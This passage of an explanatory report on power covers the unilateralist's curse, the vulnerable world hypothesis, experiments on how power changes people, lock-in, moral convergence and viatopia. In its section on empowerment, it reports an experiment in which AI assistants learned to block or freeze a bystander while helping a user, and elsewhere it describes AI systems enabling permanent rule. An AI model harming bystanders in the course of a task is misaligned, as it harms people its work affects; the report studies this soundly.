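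The curse is reversed when any member of a group can block an act, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can, because one member's mistake can then stop a good act. The table compares four ways for the landowners to decide, assuming that each landowner also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good act.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead |
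|---|---|---|
| One landowner, chosen in advance | 10% | 90% |
| Anyone can act alone | 65% | Almost 100% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 35% |
| At least six must agree | 0.01% | 99.8% |

The group has the same reach in every row. Majority voting does best because several landowners must make the same mistake before it affects the result, and their mistakes are independent. If they all relied on the same faulty survey, they would be right or wrong together, and every rule would give the figures in the top row.

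People who can't hold a vote can still allow for the curse. Each can ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, since his own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work through an example in which the values of possible acts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each agent's estimate also has a standard deviation of 1. An agent who alone can act should do so whenever his estimate is above 0. With two agents, each should act only if his estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Letting only the tallest person decide works nearly as well and needs no calculation, though few groups would accept it. Another option is for each person to act only if he expects that a majority would approve.

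But it isn't obvious who should count towards the majority. A vote among people able to act leaves out the villagers. It also leaves out anyone who thought the act so bad that they never acquired the ability to do it, as Bostrom and colleagues point out.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted doctors to wash their hands. Dissenters risk anything from lost funding to execution, so a general rule of conformity would add to pressure that is already strong enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have made history go better. They suggest that people may remember dissenters' successes more easily than their failures, and that the curse may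 have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

A reader of the post observed that the model also assumes everybody wants the same thing. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, so her case is weak evidence about how well-meaning people should treat each other's opinions. Semmelweis is a better counterexample, because his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live but shared a mistake about how to save them. A vote can't correct an error that most voters share. His remedy was also easy to give up if it failed, whereas nobody could undo the release of the rabbits. The case for letting people act alone is therefore strongest when others can undo the results.

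### Weapons that anyone could build

Better voting rules don't stop people who want to cause harm. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to build one.

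He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

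- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

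The formula for the unilateralist's curse applies here too, with malice in place of error. Suppose that each person who can build such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If 1,000 people can build it, the chance that somebody uses one that year is 0.1 per cent. If a million can, the chance is 63 per cent, although people are no more malicious than before.

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. If anyone could build the weapon at home, this might mean watching everybody all the time. He regards the hypothesis as an open question. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* disagrees with him, but accepts that he defends surveillance only "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations might outweigh the case for it.

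Another critique, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. Their small number is less reassuring than it sounds, because even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The point about technology is stronger, since the hypothesis concerns only a world in which development continues.

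Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, also doubts that invention is as random as drawing from an urn. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones in steps they can explain, so he thinks researchers could map the dangerous branches of technology in advance and avoid them. He adds that surveillance might create the people it is supposed to stop, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilisation. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth.

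A novel can't show how large this effect is. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks, it would do more good than harm unless it multiplied the number of attempts by a hundred. But if it stopped only half of them, doubling the number of attempts would cancel the benefit.

### Raising one person's power at another's expense

Power can also move from one person to another without anyone intending it. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained artificial assistants to increase the empowerment of a simulated user who shared a small grid of squares with a bystander. The assistants never learned what either of them wanted. In one version, the user and the bystander could each earn a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. They weren't competing, because both could stand on the star at once.

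The user began in a corner behind some boxes. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box into a hallway that the bystander needed, although it could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way without moving the box. The bystander's empowerment and rewards fell. This happened with all four measures that Yang and colleagues used to define the assistant's aim, including one that counted the states the user could reach. When they let an assistant freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so.

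Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star to make 110 versions of the layout. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The four exceptions were layouts with the star in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into the bystander's way. The 96 per cent rate can't be applied to homes or hospitals, because the researchers designed the layout to contain a bottleneck and kept the same walls, boxes and starting positions throughout. Moving the goals was also unlikely to change what the assistant did, since it ignored everyone's goals. The experiment does show that this kind of harm can happen without malice or a conflict between the two people's goals.

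One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But it also reduced the user's rewards. Yang and colleagues had expected the remedy to be less effective at protecting the bystander, and they question whether the assistant is still useful to the user. Adding the two figures also assumes that a given amount of empowerment is equally important whoever has it, which is a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the measure.

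### What power does to the people who have it

A few people with great power might prevent many harmful acts by others, but they could also commit such acts themselves. Someone who chose these people carefully would still need to know whether power would change them.

The most famous evidence is among the weakest. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly divided young men into guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some of the guards humiliated the prisoners, and he stopped the experiment after six days. Thibault Le Texier later found in the archives that the organisers had told the guards much about how to behave. When Stephen Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for British television, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

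Other researchers have tried to produce a feeling of power in the laboratory. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Of those who wrote about having power, 33 per cent drew an E that looked backwards to other people, compared with 12 per cent of those who wrote about someone having power over them. Galinsky's team concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. But the experiment had only 57 participants, and the effect did not appear when a project called Many Labs 3 repeated it with thousands of participants at about 20 universities.

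Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Some options enriched the leader but reduced the group's total pay. In a study with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more discretion chose such options more often. In a second study, with 240 participants, leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them behave worse over time.

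Some of this may be due to opportunity rather than corruption. A leader with more ways to take money may take more of it without having become greedier, just as the landowner who preferred the high dam looked harmless until she could build one. If power only reveals what people were already like, choosing better leaders might be enough, though their earlier conduct may be a poor guide. If power changes people, even a good leader needs a limited term or somebody able to remove her. The evidence that power leads people to take more for themselves is fairly good, but it comes from short experiments with small sums of money, so it can't show how someone would behave after decades of ruling a country.

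### Control over successors

C. S. Lewis, the writer and literary scholar, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the tool. His examples were that people can deny others a seat on an aeroplane or influence them through wireless broadcasts, and that each generation can use contraception to decide who will exist in the next.

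Lewis therefore denied that human power simply grows from one generation to the next. Each generation gains power over its successors by shaping the world they inherit, and limits the power of its predecessors by rebelling against what they left. He imagined a generation that could make its descendants whatever it wanted, through eugenics and a perfected science of education. Later generations would have better machines but less power, because their ancestors would have decided how those machines were used. He expected this generation's power to belong mostly to a few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners. He thought they too would eventually lose control, because once they had rejected traditional morality, they could act only on their own impulses, which they did not choose.

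The later generations are weaker even though their machines let them bring about more futures than any earlier people could. In this report's terms, their reach has grown, but their ancestors have fixed how they choose. Their ancestors therefore control the outcome, as a programmer controls what a robot does however strong its arms are. All parents influence what their children will want, but Lewis argued that earlier teachers had little success in this and obeyed the same morality they taught, so they couldn't make their pupils into just anything. The argument doesn't show that planned descendants would have bad lives. They might flourish if the Conditioners chose well, but they couldn't correct a mistake built into them.

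Regimes have ended because rulers died, subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove these causes of change, so control could lead to lock-in. A ruler could leave behind an AI system that pursued the same goals forever and checked its copies against one another for errors. Machines that always obeyed could replace soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

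Suppose that each year a regime has a 2 per cent chance of ending through a ruler's death, a 2 per cent chance of ending through revolt and a 1 per cent chance of ending through invasion. Its expected lifespan is about 20 years. If its rulers stop dying, this rises to about 33 years, and if revolt also becomes impossible, to 100. The regime becomes permanent only when it has removed every cause of change, so the power to remove the last one matters far more than the power to remove the others.

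Lock-in can happen even when many groups share power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that superintelligent AI could enable "iron-clad contracts". Groups might use these to bind themselves permanently to an agreement, which could protect a minority's rights against every later majority but could also protect an unfair bargain.

### Whether powerful people will aim at the good

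Who holds power would matter much less if everyone would eventually use it the same way. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of its drafts expected even a global dictator to work out what was best and do it. For this to happen, people's moral views would have to converge, the view they converged on would have to be correct, and they would have to be motivated to act on it. They would also need to care about doing whatever turns out to be best, not just about some cause they now believe is best.

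People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement is a poor guide to what people would do once they had plenty of them. With modest powers, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both cure diseases. With enormous powers, the first may create beings in a state of undifferentiated bliss, which the second considers nearly worthless. The correlation between two people's values can therefore fall as their reach grows, and as we saw earlier, greater reach is worth less to an evaluator when the correlation is low. Forethought compares moral reflection to people walking from the same place in different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

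Moral progress is also weaker evidence than it seems. People today approve of the values that won, but they would probably have approved of other values if those had won instead. Victims of past injustices helped end them by protesting and striking, but chickens can't do either, and people might design digital workers that never complain.

Another hope is that wealth will make people generous. A person's own needs become less pressing as she gets richer, so she might eventually spend most of her money on doing good, even if she only weakly wants to. Billionaires have about $16 trillion between them, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. This is only weak evidence about how people a million times richer would behave. But their selfish desires might never be satisfied, because someone can always want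 to own more galaxies or build more shrines to himself.

Forethought gives a more general argument from the nature of morality. If there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it may well seem strange to most people, and they might not act on it even if they knew it. If there is no such truth, different people have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. Even two people who valued only pleasure might still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. The argument is more persuasive if only a narrow range of futures are nearly as good as possible, as fussy views imply. On an easygoing view, people could disagree about a great deal and still produce a good future.

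### Trade and threats

A good outcome may require only a few people to aim at the good, if they can trade with the rest. A millionaire who loves Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's money, because most owners care less about the coins than he does. Trade can serve moral aims in the same way. If most people would be content with a happy Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill the universe with happiness, the minority could take all the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

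Trade helps groups much less when each wants as much as possible of something different. If two such groups each control half of all resources, neither can give anything up without losing by its own standard. They gain only if they find a use of resources that both value. For example, one group might care about bliss and the other about wisdom. If they could create beings that were 80 per cent as good as possible by each group's standard, both would get 80 per cent of what they wanted instead of 50. Similar views may be harder to combine than very different ones. For example, two groups that worship different gods can't easily share a temple, but either could probably reach a bargain with an environmentalist.

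Concentrating power makes trade less helpful, because the people with the best values may have nothing to trade. Suppose one person in 1,000 would aim at the good. If ten people chosen at random hold all the power, there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them would do so. With 1,000 holders the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 per cent. The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula, so spreading power makes it more likely both that someone will do terrible harm and that someone with good aims will have a share to bargain with.

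It also makes threats more likely. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torment animals unless he gives her what she wants. Like the ferry company's promise to fight, her threat works only if he believes she would carry it out. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never been there. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they care about what others might harm and may be less willing to make threats themselves.

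Even a few carried-out threats could ruin a future, depending on how good and bad combine. Suppose a civilisation uses 990 of its 1,000 units of resources to create good things and 10 to carry out threats, and each unit spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. On a linear view, the future keeps 98 per cent of its possible value. With the bounded formula from the last section, it keeps almost all of its value if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula. If we apply the formula to each separately, the value is 0.999 − 0.909 = 0.09. Forethought therefore thinks that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, but isn't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

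These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic overall. If humanity survives, he used to put the expected value of the future at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

Someone who doubts that others will ever share her values might decide to seek power for herself. Forethought considers a person with a billionth of the world's power, in a future on course to be a hundred-millionth as good, by her standard, as it would be if she held all the power. If nobody else's values converge with hers and she increases her power a hundredfold, the future becomes a millionth as good. If values do broadly converge, much more is at stake in helping everyone. If the future would be 10 per cent as good as the best possible one should humanity survive, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth of the best future's value. Forethought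 thinks a person who devoted her life to it could raise the chance by more than that. Its argument doesn't cover someone who could seize a large share of the world's power, who would have more to gain by her own standard and would be more dangerous to others.

### Viatopia

Even if nobody knows which future is best, people can still try to reach a good position to look for it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is on track to reach a near-best future. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but there may be others.

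The idea lies between two older ones. Utopians describe an ideal society and aim for it, but their ideals have usually appalled later generations. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Forethought thinks this isn't enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people need some way to decide which should come first. It suggests a provisional list of what a viatopia might need:

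- wealth, scientific knowledge and advanced technology
- the ability to avoid wars and to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk
- a wide range of futures that remain possible
- people who are able and willing to reflect on their values
- public debate in which better arguments win over time
- ways of making decisions that help people achieve what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

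The definition alone is not very informative. It guarantees that a society on track for a near-best future is a good one to be in, just as defining power as the ability to get what you want without any downside guarantees that power is useful. The list is more informative, but several items on it only increase what a society can do. Wealth and technology, for example, would help a society with terrible aims just as much as one with good aims. So whether a society with these advantages is on track depends mostly on the items about reflection, debate and decisions.

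Those are also the items people are most likely to fight over. Anyone who designs a debate so that better arguments win needs some idea of which arguments are better, and whoever writes the rules could influence the result for a very long time. The designers would be somewhat like Lewis's Conditioners, although they would control how people decide, not what they want. In their defence, people who disagree about goals can often agree on how to decide, as they do when they accept an election their side lost. But this usually depends on having another election later. A procedure that settled the future permanently would be harder to accept.

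The list also includes arrangements that are hard to overturn and a wide range of possible futures. If humanity needed 1,000 years to reflect, and its institutions had a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting long enough. A 90 per cent chance would require an annual risk of about 0.01 per cent. Institutions that could resist every ambitious group for that long would have much of the power needed for lock-in, and they would also protect their founders' mistakes. A viatopia could divide this power among ten bodies and let them change the basic rules only if all ten agreed. If those bodies erred independently and as often as the ten landowners, they would almost never adopt a harmful change, but they would reject a good one 65 per cent of the time.
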